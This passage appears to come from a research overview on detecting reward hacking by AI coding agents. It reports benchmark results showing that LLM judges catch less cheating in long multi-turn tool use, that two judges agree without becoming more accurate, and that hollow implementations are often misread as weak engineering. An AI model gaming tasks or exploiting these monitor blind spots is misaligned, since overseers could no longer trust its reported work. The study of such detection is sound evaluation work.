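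Gabor and colleagues expected cheating to be harder to detect in larger bodies of code and more complex tasks. Results from a later benchmark, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), are consistent with this. *RH-Detect* combined data from eleven public collections and tested six models as detectors on 5,021 responses from six of those collections. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.962 and an accuracy of about 93 percent. But the four strongest models that covered all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections in which agents used tools over many turns, and they caught a much smaller share of the cheating there.

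Those two collections differ from the rest in length, type of task and labelling method, so the number of turns may not have caused the drop. Quan and colleagues mostly tested small, inexpensive models, and a stronger model might do better. They also made no comparison with hidden tests, so their results concern how well judges detect cheating and don't show whether hidden tests would have added anything.

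A second judge is a limited safeguard. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed as judges on 93.6 percent of runs. On 25 cases chosen for their difficulty, each matched the human label 19 times. The two models agreed on 23 of these cases and matched the human label on 18 of those 23, so their agreement was hardly more reliable than either verdict alone.

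Judges may also notice a defect but misclassify it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models tended to treat hollow implementations as poor engineering rather than cheating, even with more specific instructions. That distinction matters for studying dishonesty in agents, but an operator who only wants to know whether the work is complete can ignore it, because a hollow implementation is unfinished either way.

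An outside check can also cause problems. *LoopSkill* reports that its gateway held back seven correct patches. For a short program with clear requirements, it is probably enough to run good tests and have a model read the result.
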